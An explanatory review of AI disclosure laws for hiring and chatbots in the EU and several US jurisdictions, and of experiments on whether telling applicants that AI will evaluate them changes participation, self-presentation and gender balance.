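# Do AI disclosure requirements change who takes part, how they behave and how biased the outcomes are?

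## What must people be told about AI, and how could that change outcomes?

AI disclosure requirements are legal duties to tell people that an artificial intelligence (AI) system is assessing them or talking to them. The European Union, New York City and several US states have enacted them, mostly for hiring and chatbots. One of the newest, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. In the United States, these notices are partly replacing an older remedy, the compulsory bias audit, which compares a tool's results across groups such as men and women. Bloomberg Law's *Colorado Joins States Favoring AI Disclosure Over Audit Mandates* (2026) describes this shift and includes Colorado and Connecticut among the states making it.

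Lawmakers intend a notice to inform people, but people may also act on what they learn. For example, an applicant for an office job might read in an invitation to a recorded video interview that an AI will score her answers. She can apply elsewhere instead. She can go ahead but describe herself differently, perhaps by emphasizing her exam results and leaving out the story about calming an angry customer, because she assumes an AI will score only the results. Or she can try to game the score by repeating phrases from the job advertisement or reading from a script placed just behind the camera.

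A participation effect occurs when a notice changes who applies, continues or stays in a conversation. A self-presentation effect occurs when a notice changes how the same people describe themselves. Gaming means changing what the evaluator sees to score better, without changing the quality that the score is meant to measure. The line between self-presentation and gaming is not always clear. If the notice prompts the applicant to mention a real spreadsheet qualification that she would otherwise have left out, the employer learns something true about her. If the script makes her sound more fluent than she is, her score rises without any improvement in her fluency. Someone who sees only the scores cannot tell these cases apart, so a test for gaming needs a second, independent measure of the quality.

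Any of these responses can change how biased a hiring process is, or looks, without any change to the software. For example, if a notice puts off mainly the weaker male applicants, the men who remain will pass at a higher rate, which will change the gap between men's and women's pass rates.

### The kinds of notice

An evaluator notice states that an AI will assess a person. An interaction notice states that the person is talking to a machine. A criteria notice goes further and states what the AI measures or rewards, such as how well an answer is structured.

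One message can give more than one of these notices. An applicant who speaks to an automated interviewer may be told at once that the voice is a machine and that the machine will grade her. A customer who asks an airline's chatbot about a lost suitcase gets only an interaction notice, since nobody is grading him. The type of notice matters most for gaming. An applicant who gets only an evaluator notice has to guess what will score well, and she may guess wrong. A criteria notice gives her something specific to aim for. It may also lead her to acquire the skill being graded, which would benefit everyone and would not be gaming.

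### What the laws require

The table sets out the main duties as they stood in early December 2026.

| Law | Who gets the notice | Content | Timing | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | People who interact directly with an AI system | That it is an AI system, unless this is obvious | By the first interaction | Applies since 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | People about whom certain "high-risk" systems make or help make decisions, including job applicants | That they are subject to the system | The article fixes no moment | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
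| New York City Local Law 144 | Job candidates and employees who live in the city | That an automated tool will assess them, and which qualifications and characteristics it uses | At least 10 business days before use | Enforced since July 2023 |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act | Applicants who record a video interview | That AI may analyse the video, how the AI works, and what general types of characteristics it evaluates | Before the interview, with the applicant's consent | In force since January 2020 |
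| Illinois Human Rights Act, as amended | Employees, in the words of the statute | That the employer uses AI in recruitment, hiring, promotion and similar decisions | Left to state rules | In force since January 2026 |
| Colorado's automated-decision act | Job applicants and others facing a "consequential decision" | That the organisation uses AI in the decision, and how to learn more; after a bad outcome, the part that the AI played | Before use; then within 30 days of the outcome | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

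In the EU, the two duties were originally due to start on the same date, but a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, gave them different dates. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) reports that the duty to tell users they are interacting with an AI kept its August 2026 date, while the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including many used in employment, moved to December 2027. The Omnibus also gave some providers extra time to label synthetic text and images. This extra time does not apply to systems that interact directly with people, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a guide from the Slovenian regulator.

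An applicant in Paris must already get an interaction notice if a talking machine interviews her, but the AI Act does not yet entitle her to an evaluator notice if she records her answers alone and an AI scores them afterwards. (The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, separately requires disclosure of important decisions made solely by automated means, but that helps her less if a recruiter makes the final decision.) This gap may outlast 2027. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), high-risk systems on the market before 2 December 2027 come under the new rules only if someone substantially modifies them after that date, though systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. A private employer that buys a screening tool in 2026 could therefore use it for years without having to tell applicants under Article 26, as long as nobody substantially modifies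 it.

The older American laws require more detail. New York City's law and the Illinois video law both require something close to a criteria notice, because employers must tell applicants what the tool assesses as well as that it is used. Neither requires employers to publish a scoring formula, and the "general types of characteristics" disclosed under the Illinois video law could be as vague as "communication skills". New York City's notice must also explain how to request an alternative selection process, although the city's rules do not require employers to offer one. The text of the 2026 Illinois amendment is much less detailed. It requires notice that AI is in use and leaves the circumstances, timing and form of that notice to the state's Department of Human Rights.

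The Colorado General Assembly requires employers to disclose their use of AI in two stages. Before the tool influences a decision, the employer must give a "clear and conspicuous" statement that it used or will use the tool, plus directions for finding out more. This is a bare evaluator notice, and a prominent public posting or a link near the point of application is enough. After a rejection, the employer has 30 days to describe the AI's role in plain language and explain how the applicant can ask which categories of personal data the AI used and where they came from. By then the applicant cannot change her application, but she can use what she learns in her next one, particularly if many employers buy the same product.

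The number of applicants who get Colorado's notice depends on the phrase "materially influence". The act covers tools whose output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the outcome. It excludes software that only summarises documents for a human reader. On 19 November 2026, the state's Attorney General adopted rules that read the phrase broadly. Staney (2026) explains in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* that the rules presume a score influenced the decision if the recruiter saw it before or while deciding. The employer can rebut this presumption with evidence of a real independent review. So the common arrangement in which software ranks applicants and a person chooses among them will usually require a notice.

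California's regulations, which also take effect on 1 January 2027, require a longer notice than Colorado does but cover fewer applicants. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares the two regimes. California businesses must give notice at or before the time they collect the data. The notice must cover the categories of personal information that affect the output, the type of output, how the business uses it and what role any human plays. This is closer to a criteria notice than anything Colorado requires in advance. But California's rules apply only to tools that substantially replace human decision-making, and only to businesses above certain size or data thresholds.

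Since October 2026, Connecticut has required companies to tell applicants when they use AI in hiring (Giella, 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*). From January 2027, a second Colorado statute requires chatbot operators to disclose that users are dealing with an AI and not a human (Colorado Attorney General, *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*).

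Colorado's hiring duty will start with little enforcement. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026 to overturn an earlier version of the law, and a federal magistrate judge suspended enforcement. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* reports that the order shields alleged violations from penalties and investigation until 14 days after the court rules on a preliminary injunction. xAI has 28 days after the state's rules are finally adopted to request that injunction, and the order expressly includes rules made under replacement legislation (US District Court for the District of Colorado, 2026). Staney treats the hold as covering the new act and notes that the adopted rules are not yet final. Even without the order, only the Attorney General can enforce the act, and his department has said it will concentrate at first on "egregious and intentional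 violations". Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that such a promise does not bind later decisions.

The timing of a notice matters as much as its wording, because it limits how an applicant can respond. Ten business days' warning gives her time to rehearse or find a coach. The Illinois video law requires consent, so she can refuse the AI analysis, but the act does not guarantee her another way to be considered for the job. Colorado requires notice before the tool is used, which may be after she has sent her CV. At that point she can withdraw her application but not revise the CV.

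### Silence is the right comparison

Most experiments on this subject tell one group that an AI will assess them and another that a human will. Comparing the groups is a sensible way to find out how people feel about being judged by machines, but a disclosure law changes only whether applicants are told about the AI. The employer uses the same AI before and after the law. The law's effect should therefore be measured against applicants who were told nothing, rather than applicants who were told a human would assess them.

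The gap between the two comparisons depends on what people assume when they are told nothing. An applicant learns little from an evaluator notice if she already assumes that software will read her CV, but a lot if she expects a manager to read it. These assumptions change over time, and people have had good reason to change them lately. Giella describes employers using AI agents to score and reject CVs before any person reads them, and applicants using AI to write them. In such a market, the sentence "a human will assess you" also gives applicants new information, and may attract them. An experiment that uses it as the neutral condition may therefore be measuring the appeal of a human assessor as much as the deterrent effect of an AI one.

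To measure the effect of the AI's own scoring separately, a researcher gives the same finished applications to the AI and to human raters and compares whom each would select. Measuring the effect of the notice requires keeping the same evaluator and varying only what applicants are told. If an employer introduces an AI interviewer and a notice about it on the same day, comparing its hires before and after cannot show which change caused any difference. Once a notice law applies, an employer cannot lawfully withhold the notice from some covered applicants to create a comparison group, so the cleanest evidence has to come from before the law's start date or from places the law doesn't cover.

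### When is it worth applying?

A simple condition, standard in economics, shows where a notice can act. A person applies if

*pV* − *c* ≥ *u*

where *p* is her own estimate of her chance of success, *V* is the value of the job to her, *c* is the cost of applying and *u* is the value of the best alternative use of her effort. Suppose, with invented figures, that the job is worth 10,000 euros to her, that applying costs her 150 euros' worth of time and nerves, and that her alternative is worth 300. If she puts her chance at 5 per cent, applying is worth 500 − 150 = 350 euros, and she applies. If a notice lowers her estimate to 4 per cent, applying is worth 250 and she does not. Her tipping point is 4.5 per cent.

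A notice most obviously affects the estimate *p*, which it can raise or lower. An applicant who expects human recruiters to hold her accent against her may think her chances are better with a machine. The notice can also change *V* if she infers from the automated interview that the firm is a cold place to work, or an up-to-date one. It can raise *c* if she finds talking to a camera unpleasant or worries about what happens to the recording, and lower *c* if she learns that she can do the interview at midnight. A criteria notice may raise both *p* and *c*, because she learns how to score better and so has a reason to spend time preparing.

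The condition also implies that a notice can change the mix of applicants even when it changes everyone's beliefs by the same amount. A second applicant with the same estimate but an alternative worth only 100 euros still applies at 4 per cent. People who were close to indifferent about applying drop out first, and they are likely to include those with good alternatives.

The silent baseline fits into the same arithmetic. Let *q* be the probability that an applicant who hears nothing assigns to being assessed by an AI. Write *p*ₐ for her chance of success with an AI and *p*ₕ for her chance with a human. In silence her estimate is the weighted average *q p*ₐ + (1 − *q*) *p*ₕ. The notice replaces that average with *p*ₐ, so it moves her estimate by

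(1 − *q*)(*p*ₐ − *p*ₕ).

The usual experiment measures the effect of the whole difference, *p*ₐ − *p*ₕ, but a legally required notice produces only the fraction 1 − *q* of it. The first applicant put her chances at 4 per cent with AI and 5 per cent with a human. If she thinks AI assessment is 20 per cent likely when told nothing, her estimate without a notice is 4.8 per cent, so she applies, and a notice would deter her. If she thinks it is 60 per cent likely, her estimate is 4.4 per cent, which is already below her tipping point, so she doesn't apply with or without the notice. The experiment would count her as deterred in both cases, but the law changes her behaviour only in the first.

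This assumes that the notice only tells the applicant whether an AI is involved. A real notice might also draw her attention to something she had not been thinking about, or change her opinion of the employer, and then its effect could be larger than the formula implies. Effects outside the laboratory are also likely to differ because an experiment usually puts the notice on one employer's vacancy and leaves the applicant's alternative, *u*, unchanged, while a law puts it on every covered vacancy. If her alternative is another job with the same notice, whatever she dislikes about AI assessment lowers the value of both jobs, and she has less reason to leave the first.

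## Do fewer people apply when they are told AI will evaluate them?

Telling people that AI will evaluate them probably reduces applications, but not by much. In the most direct test on real applicants, the share who finished an interview was about 3 percentage points lower among those who were told, a difference that could be due to chance. Much larger reported losses, of half or even three-quarters of applicants, come from experiments in which the employer also added a recorded or automated interview. Where researchers can separate the effect of the notice from that of the interview, the interview accounts for most of the loss.

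### Recorded interviews, with and without AI

The 3-point estimate comes from Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*. In spring 2024 they advertised three real technology jobs in the United States, for a programmer, a web designer and a content creator, and received 3,296 applications. Each applicant sent a CV and a short form, then learned by email that they had passed the first stage. The same email gave instructions for the next step, which the researchers varied at random.

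The control group only had to click a link to confirm they were still interested. A small group had to book a live Zoom interview with a person. Everyone else got a link to a recorded interview on a commercial platform, with no interviewer present. For each of the five questions, applicants had a minute to practise and up to two minutes to record an answer.

The researchers asked about half of the applicants to record video interviews and the rest to record only sound. Within each format, they told about half, by email and on the platform, that an AI would evaluate them, and told the others that the hiring team would. Whatever applicants were told, a professional recruiter and the platform's AI both scored the completed interviews, so the notice changed what applicants expected but not how the researchers assessed them.

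| Next step | Stated evaluator | Applicants | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click to confirm interest | None | 667 | 85% |
| Live Zoom interview | Human interviewer | 94 | 68% |
| Recorded audio | Hiring team | 653 | 44% |
| Recorded audio | AI | 643 | 42% |
| Recorded video | Hiring team | 598 | 39% |
| Recorded video | AI | 641 | 36% |

Across all the recorded interviews, 40% of applicants finished. This was 45 points below the control group, so the employer lost 53% of the people who would otherwise have carried on. The loss was nearly as large with a human evaluator. Among applicants who expected the hiring team to listen to an audio recording, completion was 41 points below the control group's. Naming an AI as the evaluator lowered completion by a further 3 points on average, but if the notice had no effect, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about one time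 in six (p = 0.17). Asking for video instead of audio lowered completion by 6 points, a gap that chance alone would produce much less often (p = 0.003). The AI notice had about the same effect in both formats.

Clicking a link takes less effort than any interview, so the Zoom group is a fairer benchmark than the control group, although with only 94 people its completion rate could be off by nearly ten points in either direction. On these figures, an employer that moved from Zoom interviews to AI-scored video would see completion fall from 68% to 36%. Only 39% completed the video interview with a human evaluator, so about 29 of the 32 lost points would come from the change of format, though the employer might well attribute them to the AI.

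*Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) also makes this mistake. It attributes the 53% loss to requiring an "asynchronous AI-evaluated interview", but about half of the applicants behind that figure had read that people would evaluate them.

The notice could still have an effect. The 95% confidence interval around the 3-point estimate runs from a loss of about 7 percentage points to a gain of about 1. Roughly 42% of applicants finished when they were told a human would evaluate them, so a 7-point loss would be about one in six of those who would otherwise have finished. An employer would notice that, but it would still be far less than the loss from the format.

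The design separates the effect of the notice from the effects of the interview format and the AI's scoring. But every applicant with a recorded interview learned who would evaluate it, so there is no comparison group that was told nothing. A disclosure law could therefore have a smaller effect than the one measured, about 1.5 points if applicants who are told nothing already think an AI evaluator is as likely as a human one.

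The timing could have the opposite effect, because these applicants had already sent a CV when they read about the AI and may have been reluctant to waste that effort. A notice that comes earlier, as Colorado's can, might also stop people from applying at all, but Avery and colleagues measured only whether applicants continued.

### Did the best applicants leave?

Avery and colleagues found that strong applicants also left in large numbers, on several measures of quality. Losing half the pool therefore matters more to an employer than it would if only the weaker half had left. Among people with CV scores in the top tenth, 92% carried on in the control group and 44% finished a recorded interview. Among the most experienced tenth, the figures were 89% and 36%.

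Recorded interviews deterred the most qualified jobseekers, as the researchers conclude, but they deterred most other people about as much. Applicants as a whole completed the recorded interviews at 47% of the control group's rate, compared with 48% for those with the top CV scores and 41% for the most experienced. The pool shrank considerably but did not become clearly better or worse. These comparisons combine AI and human evaluators, so they cannot show whether the notice of AI evaluation itself puts off good applicants in particular.

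The published results separate the effect of the recorded format from that of the AI notice for men and women. Both sexes were equally likely to carry on in the control group, but men were 5.1 percentage points more likely than women to finish a recorded interview (p = 0.01). Women's lower completion came with the recorded format, whoever the evaluator was. An appendix table gives no evidence that the AI notice deterred women more than men. The notice lowered completion by about 1 point among women and about 3 points among men, but the 2-point difference has a standard error of 4 points, so the notice could plausibly deter either sex somewhat more than the other.

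### Why do recorded interviews put people off?

To find out why so many applicants left, Avery and colleagues ran a second experiment with 606 people from the survey platform Prolific. All had relevant skills and said they would apply for one of the advertised jobs. Half read a hypothetical invitation to a recorded video interview, and half to a live online interview. On a scale from 0 to 10, the first group rated their likelihood of completing the interview at 8.0 and the second group at 8.8.

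The main difference in participants' beliefs was that they expected more competition in the recorded interview. They earned more for accurate guesses, and they guessed that the employer had invited 35% of applicants to the recorded interview and 21% to the live one. Combined with their other guesses, this implied about 165 people completing the recorded interview and 99 completing the live one. They also rated the recorded interview as less fair, giving it 6.6 out of 10 compared with 7.8 for the live one. Their guesses about pay, working conditions and effort hardly differed between the two.

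In terms of the condition for applying, the recorded format lowered people's estimate of their chance of success, *p*, and left the value of the job, *V*, about the same. A sense of unfairness could lower *p* further or add to the cost, *c*. When the researchers adjusted for all these beliefs, the gap in stated willingness between the two formats almost disappeared.

The evidence is stronger for competition than for fairness. The researchers then told participants what share of applicants had been invited. People who first read that it was 75% rated their likelihood of completing the interview at 6.5, compared with 8.5 for people who first read that it was 3%. Since the researchers assigned those figures at random, the belief about competition caused the difference. They did not vary fairness in this way, and people may call an invitation unfair because they dislike it.

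The invitations did not vary the evaluator either, so the experiment can explain the loss from the format but not the extra 3 points from the AI notice. It suggests why the notice added so little, though. A recorded interview already suggests that the employer can invite hundreds of people at almost no cost. An applicant who has worked that out learns little more about her chances from being told that software will score her. Mentioning AI could matter more in a process that otherwise looks personal.

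### An AI label compared with silence

In *Behavioral Responses to Algorithmic Matching*, Bana and Boudreau (2023) used emails recommending jobs to compare an AI label with no label. They worked with a platform where students at an American university find short-term skilled work. Each of 4,534 students got an email encouraging them to apply for one of eight jobs. A third of the emails attributed the recommendation to an AI matching algorithm, a third attributed it to the employer, and a third gave no source.

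Both attributions were true, because the employer had chosen keywords for each job and a search had matched them to students' LinkedIn profiles. So the researchers could change the attribution without changing the jobs, the students or the quality of the match.

On average, 8.2% of students clicked the link to the job. The AI label lowered the click rate by 2.3 percentage points compared with giving no source, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.4 to 4.2 points. (The draft's introduction wrongly gives the drop as 8.2 points, which is the average click rate.) The reported averages imply that about 9% of students clicked when the email gave no source and between 6% and 7% when it named an AI, a fall of about a quarter. Only 41% of students opened the email. Among those who did, the average click rate was 20%, and the AI label lowered clicks by 6.1 points.

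Naming the employer made a difference of only 0.1 points compared with saying nothing about the source. Students who were told nothing behaved as though the employer had picked them out. They apparently gave little thought to the possibility of an algorithm, so *q*, the probability that people assign to AI when nobody mentions it, was close to zero. The AI label could therefore have almost its full effect. However, the draft dates from May 2023, and jobseekers who now expect software at every stage would learn less from the same label.

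This design comes closest to measuring what a disclosure law changes, and it isolates the effect of a notice, but that notice was about matching rather than assessment. A student who thinks an employer has picked her out has reason to feel encouraged, and the words "AI matching" take that encouragement away. An evaluator notice on an ordinary vacancy would not have this effect, because the applicant has no reason to think she was picked out. The study also measured clicks, which take almost no effort, and many people who click never apply.

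These differences may explain why the proportional fall was about a quarter here and only about 7% in the recorded interviews. But both estimates are imprecise, and a true effect between about 5% and 16% would fit both. *Human-AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency*, by Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke, also found lower application rates in an online experiment when a language model took part in the evaluation. However, each participant considered four kinds of evaluator, which probably drew unusual attention to the evaluator.

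Bana and Boudreau also found that the AI label lowered clicks by 4.8 points among students outside science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) and by 1.5 points among STEM students. The drop among STEM students was not statistically significant, and neither was the difference between the two groups. The 2023 draft suggests that students with less technical training may be more averse to algorithms.

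The researchers' newer version, *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation*, reports a similar overall drop among 4,562 jobseekers but interprets it differently. It puts more weight on how people expect AI to affect their prospects, including how well it will match them to jobs and how many competitors it will bring in. It reports that these patterns were strongest among people with STEM backgrounds. Because the difference is statistically weak and the interpretation has changed, a person's field of training does not yet reliably predict how they will respond.

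How long the drop lasts depends on its cause. If people dislike the technology because it is unfamiliar, their dislike may fade as they get used to it. But if they stay away because they correctly expect AI to let an employer contact far more candidates, they will not return just because AI has become familiar.

To measure applicant quality, the researchers asked employers which fields of study suited each job. Students from those fields reacted to the AI label about as strongly as everyone else. Field of study is a crude measure of quality, but the result resembles the one from the recorded interviews, where fewer people took part but there was no clear change in how suitable they were.

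### When an AI conducts the interview

Some employers now also use AI to ask the interview questions. Aka and colleagues studied such a system at micro1, a recruitment platform where two of the researchers work. They advertised for a junior front-end engineer, who builds the visible part of websites, and 34,493 people applied. The platform randomly invited 25,536 of them to an AI interview that took 30 to 40 minutes and included a short coding task. Only 25% completed it. In a separate experiment with four other technical jobs, 26% did.

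These figures do not isolate the effect of a notice. The remaining applicants went straight to a recruiter without an interview at this stage, and nobody was invited to an equally long interview with a person. The 75% who dropped out may have objected to the AI, the coding task or the half hour it would take, or they may have lost interest in the job. Aka and colleagues attribute the low completion mainly to the length. In the experiment by Avery and colleagues, 40% of applicants finished the recorded interviews, which involved at most 15 minutes of practice and recording.

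The people who dropped out were similar to those who stayed. Completers' CV scores averaged only 1.4 points higher on a 100-point scale. CV scores, education, experience, age and gender together explained less than 1% of the variation in who dropped out. Finalists from the AI process were 20 percentage points more likely (standard error 12) to pass a later interview with a hiring manager who did not know how they had been selected. But the recruiters who shortlisted them had also read the AI's reports, so the better results do not show that the applicant pool had improved.

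Aka and colleagues checked the LinkedIn profiles of 3,641 applicants five months later. New jobs appeared on the profiles of 16% of the non-completers and 22% of the completers. Even among completers who failed the AI interview, the figure was 21%. The researchers conclude that the people who finished were searching harder for work. People with good alternatives may still have been more likely to drop out, because a current job that someone is happy with is a good alternative but would not appear in these data as a new job.

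Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, compared an AI interviewer with a human one at a recruitment firm in the Philippines that hires for entry-level customer service jobs. Of 70,884 applications, 67,056 were eligible and entered the experiment. The firm randomly assigned 40,103 applicants to an AI voice agent and 13,557 to a human recruiter, and let the remaining 13,396 choose.

At the start of the call, the voice agent told applicants that it was an AI and that a human recruiter would review the interview and make the hiring decision. A human recruiter did so in all three groups. This disclosure is almost the opposite of telling applicants that AI will evaluate them.

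About 5% of applicants ended their AI interview because they were unwilling to talk to an AI, and another 7% of interviews had technical problems. The 5% is the closest the experiment comes to measuring an effect on participation. But the firm didn't test the AI interviewer without disclosure, so we can't tell how many of these applicants left because of it. Some might have hung up on the same voice even if they hadn't been told it was an AI.

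Even with these losses, 9.7% of the applicants assigned to the AI got a job offer, compared with 8.7% of those assigned to a human, a 12% increase. These figures include everyone assigned to each group, even those who hung up. In the latest version of the study, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) report the same gain, with no loss of productivity among the people hired. They associate the gain with more consistent interviews that drew out more useful information. So it probably reflects how well the AI interviewed and has little to do with the notice, which did not drive away enough people to cancel it. Results from one provider, one labour market and one type of job may not carry over to others, according to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems.

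### What people choose when they have a choice

In the 2025 version of the study, 78% of the applicants who could choose their interviewer chose the AI. This is evidence against a general dislike of AI in hiring, but the procedure may have favoured the AI. If applicants did not choose in time, the AI called them, explained how it worked and then asked which interviewer they preferred, so they were already on the phone with it when they chose. Applicants also knew that a human would make the decision either way, so the result shows that they were willing to be interviewed by an AI, but not necessarily to be judged by one.

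Applicants with lower scores on the firm's language and reasoning tests were more likely to choose the AI. An option to avoid AI could therefore sort applicants by quality even when a notice alone does not. Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi of Florida State University later used the experiment to model the effects of offering this choice, which Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* summarises. In their model, if the employer ignores which interviewer applicants choose, applicants benefit and the employer makes more poor hires. If the employer considers the choice, it hires more accurately, but weaker applicants are worse off than if it had assigned interviewers at random. This holds even when applicants know that the employer is considering their choice.

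In New York City, an employer that grants a request for an alternative selection process will learn which applicant made it, and could start to treat the request as evidence about that applicant.

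## Are women and minority applicants drawn in or put off?

Telling applicants that AI will evaluate them probably changes the balance of men and women who apply only slightly. One experiment found a large shift towards women, and another found a small shift away from them. But the first result depends on a few dozen women, and a shift as small as the second would often occur by chance. There is even less evidence on race.

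### A real job in a male-dominated field

The large shift comes from an earlier experiment by three of the four researchers who ran the recorded interviews. For *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?* (2024), Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci advertised a real web developer job in the United States in the winter of 2021–22. About three-quarters of the 726 applicants were men. The researchers invited every applicant to a typed interview with five questions, such as what motivates them to achieve results, and asked for 50 to 150 words on each.

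The invitation email told some applicants that AI software would evaluate their answers and told the others that "our in-person hiring team" would. This was the only difference, and both versions gave the same short list of criteria: fit to the position, personality, work-based traits and interpersonal skills.

When applicants expected people to read their answers, 51.6% of women and 60.4% of men finished. When they expected an AI, women's completion rate rose by about 18 percentage points (p = 0.03) and men's fell by about 13 (p = 0.01). Women gained about 30 points relative to men, or 27 after adjusting for differences in training, experience and race. Because the two changes partly offset each other, overall completion was 58.3% with a human evaluator and 52.5% with an AI, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.15).

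Women made up 24% of the people invited, 22% of those who finished with a human evaluator and 29% of those who finished with an AI evaluator. The difference between the last two figures was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). This test is weaker than the one on completion rates because it uses only the 410 people who finished. So the experiment gives good evidence that men and women reacted differently, but weaker evidence that this raised the share of women in the final pool.

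Even the result for women is based on a small sample. The reported rates imply that only 49 women received the AI notice and 34 of them finished. About 25 would have finished at the completion rate of the women who expected human evaluators, so the increase amounts to roughly nine women. The 95% confidence interval for the 18-percentage-point increase is about 2 to 33 points.

As in the other experiments, the notice did not clearly change the quality of the pool. People who finished had similar qualifications and AI interview scores under both notices.

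### How much of the gain came from the notice?

The paper's summary also states that AI more than doubled the share of women among top applicants in some cases. Most of that increase came from showing raters the applicants' AI scores, not from the notice.

Avery and colleagues recruited 507 people who worked in technology, most with hiring experience, and asked each to rate four of the applicants from 0 to 100. Raters who saw first names gave men 74.5 on average and women 71.6 (p = 0.03). Raters who saw the same kind of profile without a name scored men and women almost identically. In a third group, which saw both the name and the AI's score, the gap was about 1 point and not statistically significant. Only 8% of this group's ratings came within 5 points of the AI's score, so these raters did not simply copy it.

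The researchers then combined the two halves of the experiment to estimate the share of women at different points in the ranking. Among applicants ranked in the middle, women's share was 8.6 percentage points higher with AI, entirely because of the change in who finished the interview. At the 90th percentile, it rose by 7.7 points, from roughly 5% to 12%, which is the reported doubling. There, the AI scores mattered much more than the change in who finished. The paper reports very small p-values for both increases, but they greatly overstate the certainty because the calculation copied 289 applicants many times over to make samples of 10,000.

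Irlenbusch and colleagues, whose own experiment found the opposite pattern, don't make this distinction. They describe the doubling as an effect of "the prospect of AI assessment" and attribute it largely to women's beliefs. But an employer that already shows AI scores to its recruiters would not double its share of top-ranked women by adding a notice.

### A paid application task

Irlenbusch and colleagues recruited 1,191 people in the United Kingdom, half of them women, through Prolific. Participants first did a timed test of adding two-digit numbers. They then wrote a short application for an imaginary job based on that task, describing their motivation, their strategy and how many sums they thought they had solved.

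After writing the application, each participant decided whether to submit it. The evaluator ranked each submitted application against three others. Anyone who applied would get £16 for coming first and nothing otherwise, and anyone who did not apply would get £4. In the condition for applying, *V* was £16, *u* was £4 and *c* was close to zero, because the application was already written. Someone who cared only about average earnings would apply if she thought her chance of coming first was above 25%, which is the average chance in a group of four.

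Each participant made this decision four times, once for each kind of evaluator: a person alone, a person who had seen ChatGPT's scores, ChatGPT given a person's scores, and ChatGPT alone. One decision, chosen at random, could count for payment. The table shows the share who applied in each case. Competitive participants are those who, earlier in the experiment, chose to be paid for the sums through a contest.

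| Group | People | Human only | Human decides, AI advises | AI decides, human advises | AI only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All women | 590 | 33.4% | 31.0% | 29.8% | 28.8% |
| All men | 601 | 33.1% | 32.4% | 30.9% | 30.0% |
| Non-competitive women | 406 | 23.4% | 20.0% | 19.2% | 19.2% |
| Non-competitive men | 379 | 20.3% | 20.1% | 16.6% | 15.8% |
| Competitive women | 184 | 55.4% | 55.4% | 53.3% | 50.0% |
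| Competitive men | 222 | 55.0% | 53.6% | 55.4% | 54.1% |

Replacing the human with an AI lowered applications by 4.6 points among women (p = 0.010) and 3.2 points among men (p = 0.048). The paper concludes that the effect was stronger for women, but its tables contain no test of the difference. The p-values imply a standard error of about 2.4 points for the 1.4-point gap between the sexes, so if men and women reacted the same way, chance would produce a gap at least this large more than half the time. The experiment therefore supports a small drop in applications from both sexes, but gives no real evidence that women were more reluctant.

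The drop grew with the AI's role. For men and women together, it was 1.5 points when a person decided with AI advice (p = 0.18), 2.8 points when the AI decided with human advice (p = 0.01) and 3.9 points when the AI decided alone. The first case is closest to the common arrangement that Colorado's notice will cover, in which a recruiter sees a score and then chooses. Any deterrent effect there looks small and could be zero.

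### Does competitiveness explain who is put off?

Irlenbusch and colleagues expected people who like competition to be less sensitive to the choice of evaluator. They measured competitiveness with a method devised by the economists Muriel Niederle and Lise Vesterlund. Before one round of sums, participants chose between 40 pence for each correct answer and a contest that paid £1.60 per correct answer to the best of four people and nothing to the rest. Thirty-seven percent of men and 31% of women chose the contest.

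This choice strongly predicted who would apply. More than half of the competitive participants applied to a human evaluator, compared with less than a quarter of the others. It is much less certain that the choice also predicts who will be put off by an AI. The researchers conclude that non-competitive people drove the overall drop, because their applications fell significantly and those of competitive people did not. But the largest fall in the table, 5.4 points, is among competitive women. That fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.11), partly because there were only 184 women in the group. A direct test of whether competitive people reacted less to the AI-only evaluator found no significant difference in the whole sample, though there was a weak sign of one among men.

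The experiment also measured competitiveness by whether participants chose to enter their score from an earlier round into a contest, which meant competing without having to perform again. Under this measure, AI-only evaluation lowered applications by 9.7 points among competitive women and by 2.5 points among non-competitive women. The paper describes this check as confirming its main results, but for women it reverses the pattern. Competitiveness affects how often people apply, but this experiment cannot establish whether it makes them less likely to be put off by AI.

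The published application rates do not match the paper's most striking claim, that non-competitive women received the best scores from the AI yet applied least often. When the evaluator was AI-only, 19.2% of non-competitive women applied, compared with 15.8% of non-competitive men. Both rates were lower than with the human evaluator, by about the same amount (4.2 points for the women and 4.5 for the men). Non-competitive women's average AI score was only barely the highest, at 6.2 on a scale from 1 to 10, and almost the same as that of competitive women (p = 0.81).

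There is better evidence that these women underestimated themselves. They expected the AI to give them 5.9 and it gave them 6.2 (p = 0.041). Competitive men overestimated themselves by much more, expecting 6.8 and getting 4.7, which may help explain why they kept applying. But participants reported these expectations after deciding whether to apply, and some may have adjusted them to fit their decisions.

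### Do women expect less bias from an AI?

Avery and colleagues proposed that women's completion rose in the web developer experiment because women who expect human recruiters to mark them down for their sex may put their chance of success, *p*, higher with an AI. To test this, they surveyed 129 other people in the US technology workforce, who read about the job and both kinds of evaluation.

Among the women, 71% expected some bias against their own sex from a human hiring team and 59% expected it from an AI. Among the men, the figures were 53% and 47%. The gap was larger for women (12 points) than for men (6 points), which fits the explanation. But the evidence is weak, because with samples this small the difference between the two gaps could easily be chance.

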